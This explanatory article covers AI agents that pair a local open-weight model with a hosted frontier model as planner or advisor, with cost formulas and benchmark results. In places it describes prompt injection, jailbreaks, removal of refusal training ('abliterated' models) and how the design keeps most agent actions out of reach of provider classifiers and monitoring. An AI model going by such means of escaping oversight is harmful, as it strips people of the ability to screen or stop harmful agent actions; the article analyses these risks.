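# AI agents that pair a local open-weight model with a frontier model as remote planner: how they work and what makes them risky

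## Open-weight models, hosted models and agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Most agents use one model, but a two-tier agent uses two. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, runs one model on their own hardware to do most of the work. A stronger model, accessed over the internet, plans the work or advises on the hard parts. This arrangement is cheap and keeps most data on the operator's hardware, but it also means that no AI company can monitor or switch off the model taking the actions.

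### Weights and hosting

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. The weights contain everything the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry and the habit of declining certain requests. The software that turns weights into text is free and widely available, so anyone with the weights file and a large enough computer can run the model.

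Some developers publish their models' weights. The best-known open-weight families today are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the GLM models of Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Open-source releases are rare. *The state of open source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the formal definition of open source.

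A user who downloads a model's weights can run the model privately, train it further for a special task, copy it and keep it permanently. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these benefits and adds that nobody else can change or retire the user's copy. For the same reasons, a developer who later regrets a release cannot take it back.

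With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends text through a web page or a programming interface (API) and gets text back. The provider can read and screen each request, replace the model, or close the user's account. Nearly all frontier models, the most capable models currently available, are hosted, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT.

### The agent loop

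A model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a harness, which is ordinary software that passes messages to the model, runs the actions it requests and enforces permissions. When a programmer types "the invoice tests are failing, fix them" into a coding assistant, the harness repeats a short cycle.

1. It sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and the record of the work so far.
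2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "read file" with the name of the file.
3. The harness checks the tool call against its permissions, asks the programmer for approval if the rules require it, and runs the call.
4. It adds the result to the record and goes back to the first step.

A small repair may take a dozen rounds and a large one several hundred. The model itself never accesses the disk. Raschka shows this in *Using Local Coding Agents* with a test in which local models return tool calls and nothing runs them. How much an agent can do therefore depends heavily on the harness. In Qwen Code, the open-source harness Raschka examined, the agent can read files in the project folder by default. Changes to files generally need approval, and shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system) need it unless the user turns on a permissive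 mode.

Whatever an agent reads goes into the same record as its instructions, so a sentence planted in a web page or a file can steer it. This is called prompt injection, and approval gates reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The harness can also work with different models. Raschka connects the same local model to harnesses from Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes running a Chinese open-weight model inside Anthropic's Claude Code with little trouble. A harness that can switch models between sessions can also switch them between steps, and a two-tier agent needs little more than that.

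### Where the guardrails sit

To prevent harmful use, developers train models to refuse some requests. This training is stored in the weights, so it remains in a downloaded copy, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. The other safeguards are on the provider's servers: classifiers (separate models that screen requests and replies for content about topics such as weapons or hacking), monitoring of account behavior over time, staff review and bans. AISI points out that these server-side measures require control over access to the model.

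A local model thus has one layer of guardrails, while a hosted frontier model has all of them. This difference comes from the hosting, not the licence, since a company that serves an open-weight model to customers can put its own classifiers in front of it. The approval gates in a harness instead protect the operator from the agent's mistakes, and the operator can turn them off.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the one remaining layer works when nobody has tampered with it. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled with no added classifiers, as a self-hosting operator would, and compared it with American models in their public, fully safeguarded form. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious hacking purpose, even when the testers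 added a jailbreak (wording meant to get round refusals). It never refused on ten agent tasks that called for building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The exploit tasks had no openly malicious framing, which CAISI thinks explains the difference. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

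GLM-5.2 did better on prompt injection. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it in a simulated office of emails, calendars and documents. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI treats its findings on refusals as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because its testers used only prompts and did not modify the weights.

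### Two meanings of "local"

People call a model local whether it runs on a laptop or on a rack of servers in a company's basement. These machines differ mainly in how much memory they have. A computer has to hold all the weights at once, so a model needs roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, plus working space for the text in progress. Quantisation reduces the total by storing each parameter less precisely, with some loss of quality.

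Qwen3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but is fast because it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token (word fragment). According to Raschka, it is a 22-gigabyte download, or roughly five bits per parameter, and needs about 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory to run. On a recent Mac Mini, a good but ordinary desktop computer, it produced about 40 tokens a second. Raschka considers anything above 20 to 30 reasonable for agent work.

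Some open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, are so large that an operator can run them privately only on a server or rented machines. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.2's base model has 700 billion parameters. CAISI ran a version with one byte per parameter, or about 700 gigabytes of weights, on Nvidia data-centre chips. One of those chips, the H200, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill five. Moonshot AI's newest model is larger still, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "3T-class", meaning around three trillion parameters. Some programs for running models at home also offer hosted ones. Ollama, a popular example, offers GLM-5.2 from its own cloud.

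### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are some three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill and on who measures. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 rests on a method from human exam research. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

Fitting this to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks gives each model a single ability score. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In a separate fit for hacking skills, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. These scores are averages, and results vary widely between domains.

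| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Best closed model tested (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported bugs | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad-level science | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
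| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |

The near-tie in mathematics is weak evidence of equal ability, since every model in the comparison scores close to full marks. The wide gaps are on long software and hacking tasks with many tool calls, the kind of work people build agents for. Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

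Newer open-weight models score higher than earlier ones but have not closed the gap with closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. As of December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These counts exclude models that labs have but do not sell. They also grow daily until the next release; Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

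Open-weight models lag further behind on hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated the lag at six to seven months for the research group Epoch AI in October, using GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A joint British and American test in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), used a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, the newer Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. By December 8, the British institute, AISI, had reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an open-weight model matched a restricted Anthropic model from June on three new, better-defended networks. AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held".

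All of these figures describe models that need a server. Models that run on a desktop are further behind the frontier, and the gap is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Benchmark scores make the gap look smaller than users find it. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) notes that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 scores 77.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Taken at face value, that would put a desktop model ahead of GLM-5.2, which is about 25 times its size and scored 75.3% in CAISI's testing. More likely, testers run the benchmark differently (CAISI's scores on it tend to be low) and developers tune their models for it. Ellis, who runs a small software firm, finds local models useful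 but does not trust them unsupervised, because they fall into endless loops and make things up, more so after heavy quantisation.

Raschka's test of tool calls is consistent with this, though five tasks are too few to be more than an illustration. Qwen3.6 35B passed three of the five. It handled debugging and a security review but had trouble choosing which file to open or which action to take first. Gemma 4 E2B, a much smaller model, passed none.

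### Why people pair the two

A desktop model that can carry out steps but often picks the wrong one would clearly benefit from consulting a stronger model occasionally. Interconnects reported in June 2026 that users were already choosing different models for planning, the main coding and side tasks.

Cost is the most obvious reason to do most of the work locally. Agents process a lot of text because the harness resends the growing record to the model at every step. Ellis says a professional graphics card paid for itself in two or three months. Open-weight models are often cheap even when somebody else hosts them. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long hacking run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

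Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. Raschka would rather have a local model process receipts than send them to OpenAI or Anthropic. But the setup is private only if the harness doesn't send data out either. By default, Qwen Code can send usage data, such as session identifiers, to Alibaba's servers even when the model runs locally. A local model also works offline and keeps working when a provider changes its terms. In June 2026 a US export restriction effectively banned Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship, and people who had built on it had to look for alternatives.

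Some operators want fewer refusals. Their motive can be innocent, as when a provider's filters keep blocking a security team that is testing its own network, or they may want to do the harm that the filters are meant to prevent. An operator of a local model can also remove most of the refusals that remain.

In the earlier example of the programmer with failing invoice tests, a 35-billion-parameter model on the desktop reads the code, makes edits and reruns the tests, using perhaps two hundred tool calls that cost only electricity. It gets stuck twice, and each time the harness sends a short description of the problem and a few lines of code to a frontier model. The frontier model returns a plan, and the local model continues from there. The provider's classifiers can screen only those two requests, because the local model's tool calls never pass through them.

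## How the two models divide the work

In the invoice example, the local model does the work and calls the frontier model twice for help. Other two-tier agents give the frontier model a larger role, or no role once the task has started. The designs differ in what runs the loop and what uses the tools and data.

| Design | Runs the loop | Touches tools and data | Frontier model's part |
|---|---|---|---|
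| Remote planner, local workers | Frontier model, or the local executor once it has a plan | Local model | Splits up the task and sometimes combines the results |
| Local driver, remote advisor | Local model | Local model | Gives advice when asked |
| Cloud-written program | An ordinary program | The program, with a local model to read text | Writes the program and repairs it after errors |
| Escalation | Whichever model is in charge | Whichever model is in charge | Takes over the hard stretches |

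### Remote planner with local workers

MinionS, a system from Stanford University, answers questions about long documents without sending the documents to the frontier model. In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4o, then a leading hosted model, with open-weight models of one to eight billion parameters. The planner has to divide up a document it has not read, so it writes code to do this.

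1. Decompose: the remote model receives the question and writes a short Python function. The function runs on the operator's machine, where it cuts the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. Fewer than fifteen lines of code can produce hundreds of these small jobs.
2. Execute: the local model works through the jobs in parallel. For each one it returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, or it abstains because the chunk doesn't contain the answer. The software throws the abstentions away.
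3. Aggregate: the remote model reads the remaining answers. It then either answers the question or writes another function, which can build on the first round by, say, looking more closely at one promising chunk.

The frontier model controls this loop, but only the local model reads the document. The code the frontier model writes runs on the operator's computer, so the harness has to limit what that code can access.

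Narayan and colleagues measure cost by the remote model's tokens alone:

C_remote ∝ n_in + α · n_out

Here n_in is the number of tokens the remote model reads, n_out is the number it writes, and α is how many times more an output token costs than an input token, usually between one and five. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens at the time, so α was 4. MinionS saves money mainly because the remote model doesn't read the long document, which would make n_in very large. The formula leaves out the cost of local hardware and electricity.

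In Minion, the simpler protocol in the same paper, the local model has the document and the remote model has only the question. They exchange messages until the remote model can answer. The results below use Llama 8B as the local model. The averages cover three sets of questions, on financial reports, medical records and scientific papers.

| Set-up | Average accuracy (%) | Cost per question | Financial reports (%) | Scientific papers (%) |
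|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.4 | $0.233 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| MinionS | 70.9 | $0.042 | 80.4 | 58.2 |
| Minion chat | 63.0 | $0.008 | 80.4 | 45.0 |
| Llama 8B alone | 44.4 | $0 | 32.6 | 53.8 |

MinionS reached 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy for 18% of the cost. That percentage slightly overstates the protocol's contribution, since Llama alone already reached 61% of GPT-4o's accuracy. By a stricter measure, MinionS closed about 95% of the 28-point gap between the two models, while the chat protocol closed about 66%. The chat protocol's accuracy also varied widely by type of document. On financial reports it matched MinionS for about an eighth of the cost, but on scientific papers it did worse than the local model alone.

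Narayan and colleagues traced the chat's failures to the remote model's instructions, which often asked for several things at once over a long text. Small models struggle with both multi-part instructions and long texts. In a test with a three-billion-parameter Llama, splitting multi-part instructions into separate requests raised performance by 56 points. Lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 lowered performance by 13% on a simple extraction task. MinionS avoids both problems by giving the local model one short question about one short passage.

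The models in this study are old, and today's local models are much better, but the weakness persists in a milder form. Qwen3.6 35B had trouble choosing its first step in Raschka's test. Better models also only partly remove another limit of MinionS, which works when each piece of the answer is in one chunk. A question that depends on comparing page 3 with page 90 needs extra rounds, which cost more. If the local model wrongly abstains on the crucial passage, the remote model gets no sign that the passage exists.

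#### Planner and executor teams

Answering questions about a document is easier to divide between two models than a task that requires taking actions. An agent that repairs software or books appointments can't list all its steps in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last one. In a planner and executor team, the frontier model writes a plan, and the local model then carries it out in a loop of many tool calls.

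*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng et al., 2026) tested teams of a planner model and an executor model on five benchmarks covering general tool use, clinical records, financial documents, mathematics and software repair. The researchers tried every pairing of four hosted models, as well as teams whose executor was an open-weight model running on machines they rented. With Claude Opus 4.6 planning and Qwen3.5-27B executing, the team scored 80.6% on olympiad mathematics at a twelfth of the cost of using Claude in both roles, and 93.3% on clinical records at half the cost.

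Replacing the executor with a cheap model saves far more than replacing the planner, because the executor processes nearly all the input. It reads about 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes, mostly tool results, and typically costs six times as much per task as the planner.

The savings also depend on how busy the hardware is. Jiang and colleagues calculate the cost of a self-hosted role per task as

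C = N_GPU × price per GPU-hour × hours ÷ number of tasks.

The experiments ran whole benchmarks on H100 data-centre chips at $1.87 an hour. An operator whose machine sits idle most of the day spreads a similar cost over far fewer tasks, so each task costs more. The twelvefold saving is a reasonable guide for a company with a steady queue of work, but less so for one person with a desktop.

A mixed team's performance depends heavily on which model takes which role. Jiang and colleagues compared each team with a baseline that spent the same money but gave some tasks entirely to one model and the rest entirely to the other. On software repair, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 beat this baseline by 44 points, but with the roles reversed the team fell 8 points short of it. Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 fell 36 points short, even though both are good models. On financial documents, mixing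 made almost no difference because the four hosted models were about equally good.

To find out which role holds a team back, they upgraded one role at a time from a weak model (W) to a strong one (S) and measured the accuracy *a* of all four combinations, writing the planner first. The value of a better planner is the average of its gains with each executor:

φ_planner = ½(a_SW − a_WW) + ½(a_SS − a_WS)

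On financial documents, a planner and executor that were both Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion parameters scored 28.7%. Upgrading only the planner to 27 billion parameters lowered the score to 20.0%, upgrading only the executor raised it to 60.0%, and upgrading both raised it to 57.3%. Averaged over both sizes of the other model, upgrading the executor raised the score by 34.3 points, and upgrading the planner lowered it by 5.7. On clinical records, upgrading the planner raised the score by 29 points, and upgrading the executor raised it by 3.

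These figures come from small models, and the differences shrank with stronger ones, but the order never reversed. An operator who pays for a frontier planner may therefore gain a lot or nothing, depending on the work. Long jobs with many tool calls benefit mostly from a better executor, but a two-tier agent uses the weaker model for that role.

A frontier model can also check a plan instead of writing it. In one team tested on the tool-use benchmark, GLM-5.1 wrote a plan, GPT-5.4 reviewed it, and MiniMax-M2.7 carried it out. This team scored 83.8% at about 4 cents a task, compared with 80.4% at 7 cents when GPT-5.4 wrote the plan itself. The review helped only when the reviewer was a better planner than the model that wrote the plan.

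Atomic Object's *A Hybrid Approach to Agentic Development with Local Models* describes a small trial in which a developer had Claude Opus plan a simple blog app, then gave the same feature list to Opus and to Qwen3.6-27B on a MacBook with 48 gigabytes of memory. Both built an app that worked the first time, in under ten minutes. Opus wrote cleaner code, at an estimated cost of $4.08. On harder tasks, the developer found that Qwen got stuck, and gave those tasks to Claude instead. A plan written at the start is little help when the executor gets stuck, because the planner is no longer running.

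### Local driver with remote advisor

The advisor design keeps the frontier model available during the task. A cheaper model runs the loop, calls the tools and consults the frontier model when needed. Anthropic added this design to its service in April 2026. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which a large model delegates work to smaller ones.

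In Anthropic's version, the executor calls the advisor like any other tool, but without writing a question. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the service sends the advisor the executor's whole record, including its instructions, its list of tools and every tool result so far. The advisor has no tools of its own. It returns a plan, a correction or a recommendation to stop, usually in 400 to 700 tokens, and the executor then continues.

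The biggest reported gain is for the weakest executor. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 advising. That was 29% below the score of the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone, but the pair cost 85% less.

On a software-repair test in nine programming languages, adding Opus as an advisor raised Sonnet's score by 2.7 points and cut its cost by 11.9%. A second model can lower the total cost if its early advice helps the executor avoid mistakes, since each mistake lengthens the record. But Anthropic ran Sonnet alone with step-by-step thinking turned on, and ran the pair with thinking turned off and a special prompt, so some of the saving may come from those settings.

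Later figures are for Claude Fable 5 advising Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* puts the pair within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a hard software benchmark, at 63% of the price. The podcast SuperDataScience gives the underlying numbers for 482 tasks: about 75% at $0.75 a task for Sonnet alone, 84% at $1.40 for the pair, and 92% at over $2 for Fable alone. The result is less impressive than it first looks, because the pair costs nearly twice as much as Sonnet alone for a gain of about nine percentage points.

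Anthropic's 63% implies that Fable cost about $2.22 a task. Under the random-assignment baseline from the planner and executor study, an operator could spend the same $1.40 a task on average by giving 44% of the tasks to Fable and the rest to Sonnet, and would expect to solve about 82.5%. The advisor therefore adds about one and a half points over random assignment, which is within the noise for 482 tasks. The pair does cost less than Fable alone, but on these figures random assignment would save as much and solve nearly as many tasks.

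Anthropic's figures for the planner design look better, although they come from a different benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that a group of Sonnet 5 workers with Fable 5 as planner reached 96% of Fable 5's own score on BrowseComp for 46% of the cost. Unlike most software repair, web research splits easily into separate tasks, so these figures don't show which design is better overall.

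#### Knowing when to ask

The advisor design depends on the weaker model noticing that it needs help. Anthropic found that executors ask too rarely on coding tasks. Adding a reminder before the second turn raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points but had no measurable effect on Sonnet. However, on tasks where the executor would normally have first asked at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. One likely reason is that the advisor had little to look at yet, and the early call replaced a better one later.

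On long tasks, the record can grow too long for the advisor to read. The call then fails, and the executor continues without advice. This is most likely to happen late in the task, when the executor may need help most.

Anthropic's tool accepts only Claude models in both roles, so it doesn't work directly with a local executor. An operator can build much the same thing by adding a tool to the harness that sends text to a frontier model and returns the reply. The harness then controls what the advisor receives, from a few lines to the whole record. That choice affects the cost, the quality of the advice and how much the provider learns about the task.

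Perplexity, the AI search company, took a middle course in July 2026 with a system in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 runs as the executor in a data centre and can consult a stronger model. GLM-5.2 suits the executor role. Interconnects calls it the first open-weight model that feels right as a general agent in coding harnesses, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* adds that its MIT licence allows commercial use and that it accepts up to a million tokens of text. But it did poorly on CAISI's private software benchmark, so it clearly needs a stronger model's advice.

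### Doing the frontier model's work in advance

A frontier model can also finish its work before the agent touches any data. One way is to have it write a complete program that runs on the user's device. The program calls the apps and handles the data there, so the frontier model sees only the request. This fails when a step depends on understanding something the program finds along the way. For example, a program can fetch last week's messages from a landlord, but simple rules won't reliably identify the one in which the landlord agrees to a later payment date.

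*Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) adds a small local model to handle such steps. The cloud model writes a program that can send the local model a piece of text and a question and get back a value, such as a date, a number or one choice from a list. The local model never plans or chooses an action. If the program crashes, the device sends the error report to the cloud model, which writes a new version, up to a total of five attempts.

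The test used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The last column shows a cloud model that runs the whole loop and reads all the user's data.

| Model writing the program | Program alone (%) | With a local model to read text (%) | Cloud model in the loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 45.8 | 60.7 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42.3 | 52.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-coder-next | 33.3 | 38.7 | 59.5 |

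The local model helped in every case, by up to 14.9 points. On a harder set of tasks the gain was only 2 to 5 points. All three "cloud" models were open-weight Qwen models, so the study doesn't show how well a frontier model would do in their place.

The local model can be very small. One with two billion parameters did about as well as one with nine billion, though no model under five billion solved more than 6% of the tasks when it had to run the loop itself. Small models can evidently answer one question about one piece of text, which fits the MinionS results.

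The design is weakest at recovering from errors. When the local model reports that a text doesn't contain the requested information, the cloud model has to guess why, because it can't see the text. Its next program hit the same kind of error 55.6% of the time, while no other kind of error recurred more than 35.6% of the time. A program may also send a message before it crashes, and the next version could send it again. Radovič and colleagues found that the effects left behind by crashed programs lowered success by at most 1.8 points, but a duplicate payment outside a simulation would matter more than that figure suggests.

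OpenJarvis, another Stanford project, uses the frontier model to tune the local agent in advance. Without such tuning, a local model works badly in a harness made for a frontier model. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in two popular agents, and accuracy fell by 25 to 39 points. They attribute the drop to prompts, tool descriptions and settings written for a particular cloud model. Automatically rewriting just the prompts recovered only 5 points.

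In OpenJarvis, a frontier model reads logs of the local agent's runs, groups the failures by cause and proposes changes to the prompts, the tools, the settings or the local model itself. The software tries each change on tasks set aside for testing and keeps it if the targeted failures become rarer and nothing else gets much worse. After that, the agent runs entirely on the user's device.

The tuned agents matched or beat the best cloud model on four of eight benchmarks and scored 3.2 points lower on average. Fees to AI companies fell about 800-fold, though this excludes the cost of hardware and electricity. An agent tuned this way can't consult a frontier model when it gets a task unlike those it was tuned on. The frontier model's provider sees the logs used for tuning, but not the agent's work.

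### Routing and escalation

Routing is the simplest way to use two models. Software estimates how hard each request is, then sends easy ones to the local model and hard ones to the frontier model. This works well because many requests are easy. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, by Saad-Falcon and Narayan, summarises a study called *Intelligence per Watt*, in which local models answered 88.7% of single questions correctly.

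In that figure, a question counts as answered if any of more than twenty local models got it right. The best single model answered 71.3% correctly, up from 23.2% two years earlier. Accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold over the same period, about 3.1-fold from better models and 1.7-fold from better hardware. Local hardware is still less efficient than data-centre hardware on the same work, but a router that sends easy questions to small models can cut energy, computing and cost by 60 to 80%.

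Routing an agent's steps is harder than routing separate questions, because a wrong action changes the situation in which the agent takes its next step. In *Know When to Escalate*, Zhang, Xiang and Fleming (2026) therefore have one model pass a whole stretch of work to the other. They tested their system, CARE, on simulated household robots, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the local model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the cloud.

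At regular intervals, a critic (a second copy of the local model with a different prompt) looks at the task so far and at the action the local model proposes. It assigns one probability to leaving the local model in charge and another to bringing in the cloud model. CARE turns these into a confidence score:

c = p_local / (p_local + p_cloud)

If c falls to a lower threshold, the cloud model takes over and chooses the actions itself. It keeps choosing them until c rises to a higher threshold. The gap between the thresholds stops control from passing back and forth at every step. The models share a memory of what the robot has done and what has failed.

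| Set-up | Habitat (%) | EmbodiedBench (%) | VLABench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model acts throughout | 64.2 | 40.0 | 71.2 |
| Router picks a model for each request | 55.8 | 53.8 | 73.8 |
| Cloud model plans, local model acts | 65.0 | 52.5 | 76.2 |
| CARE | 92.5 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Cloud model acts throughout | 91.7 | 80.0 | 85.0 |

CARE did about as well as the cloud model while using it for only 24 to 34% of the decisions. Every set-up in the table, including the one in which the local model then acted throughout, started with a plan from the cloud model, so a good initial plan was not enough. Choosing a model separately for each request did worse than the local model on the Habitat tasks.

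Success depended largely on when the cloud model took over. On Habitat tasks that the local model had failed, Zhang and colleagues compared CARE with systems that called in the cloud model at random or at fixed intervals. When the cloud model handled 30 to 50% of the decisions, CARE succeeded on 88 to 93% of these tasks and the other systems on 74 to 79%. When it handled 20%, the systems differed little because most tasks needed more help than that, however well CARE timed it.

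In 20 situations where one model was about to hand control to the other, the model taking over always finished the task if it had the full shared memory. Without it, the model succeeded in only a quarter of them, because it repeated finished work or tried things that had already failed. Developers of two-tier agents must decide how much of this history to pass on. A short summary is cheaper and more private, but riskier.

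The critic sometimes makes mistakes. It never called the cloud model in 43% of the Habitat runs, and 7% of those runs failed. The results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for each benchmark and tested everything in simulation. Still, the results suggest that a separate check should decide when to hand over, rather than the model doing the work.

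CARE also gives the frontier model more power than the advisor design does. The frontier model in CARE decides what the robot does next, whereas an advisor can only make suggestions, which the local model may ignore. This difference affects who can stop the agent.

### What one task costs

The invoice repair shows how these choices affect the price. Suppose it takes 200 tool calls. The record starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 500 tokens each round, 200 of them written by the model. The harness resends the whole record each round, so the model reads about 12 million tokens in total.

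Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Text that the service has recently processed and cached (stored) costs $0.20 per million tokens to read again. Caching the text adds 25% to the normal input price, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

We assume the planner design makes three calls to the frontier model, one to write the plan and two to review progress, each with 12,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. We assume the advisor design makes two calls, each with 1,600 output tokens, which is in the middle of Anthropic's typical range when the advisor's thinking is included. If the advisor reads the whole record, 60,000 input tokens per call is realistic, since the developer Vincent Schmalbach logged 61,741 in a real call. A short description of the problem might take 3,000.

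| Arrangement | Frontier tokens in | Frontier tokens out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 alone, without caching | 11,950,000 | 40,000 | $97.20 |
| Fable 5.2 alone, with caching | 11,950,000 | 40,000 | $5.06 |
| Remote planner, three calls | 36,000 | 4,500 | $0.47 |
| Remote advisor, whole record, two calls | 120,000 | 3,200 | $1.09 |
| Remote advisor, short description, two calls | 6,000 | 3,200 | $0.18 |

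Both designs cut the bill by at least three quarters, not counting hardware and electricity. The bill depends more on how much text the advisor reads than on which design the operator picks. Using Claude Opus 5.5 as the advisor would halve the last two figures. At 40 tokens a second, the local model takes about 17 minutes to write 40,000 tokens, and even longer to read the tool results.

The savings are much smaller if the open-weight model runs on someone else's servers. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 per million cached input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 200 calls would cost about $3.40, and two advisor calls with the whole record would bring the total to $4.50. That is about 11% less than using Fable 5.2 alone, because Fable's cached tokens are now cheaper than GLM-5.2's.

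Adding an advisor can raise the cost of a small job. In Schmalbach's test, a small coding task cost $0.44 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone and $0.69 with Opus 4.6 advising, and a single call accounted for about half of the $0.69. Switching models in the middle of a task also adds cost, because each model has its own cache and the model that takes over has to process the whole record at full price (Martin, 2026, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*).

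Martin, who works at Anthropic, also suggests saving money more simply by using a strong model and having it think less. On one coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 at its low effort setting matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. An operator who cares only about price should try that before building a two-tier agent.

If the local model fails with probability *p* and Fable 5.2 then redoes the job from the start, the average cost with an advisor that reads the whole record is $1.09 + $5.06*p*. This is less than the cost of using Fable alone as long as *p* is below 78%. A local model that fails half the time would therefore still save money, provided that someone notices the failures and the failed attempts do no damage. With invoice tests, the programmer learns of a failure as soon as the tests run. An agent that sends emails or makes payments may have no such test, and it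 can't undo those actions.

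## What is lost when the local model's guardrails are removed

The local model in a two-tier agent makes the tool calls, so its guardrails largely determine what the agent will refuse to do. A downloaded model runs without the provider's safeguards, and altering its weights can then remove most of the remaining refusals.

### From hosted to downloaded to unrestricted

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went through both stages within weeks of its launch in August 2026. According to Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. An operator who downloads the model is sure to get only the trained refusals.

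An "abliterated" model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it almost never refuses. "Uncensored" is a looser term for any unrestricted model, meaning one that rarely or never refuses, however it got that way.

| Protection | Hosted model | Downloaded model | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests and replies | Yes | Only if the operator adds it | Only if the operator adds it |
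| Account monitoring and bans | Yes | No | No |
| Provider can correct or withdraw the model | Yes | No | No |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Few left |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Still absent | Still absent | Absent unless someone trains it back in |

The harness's approval prompts aren't in the table because they work the same way with any model.

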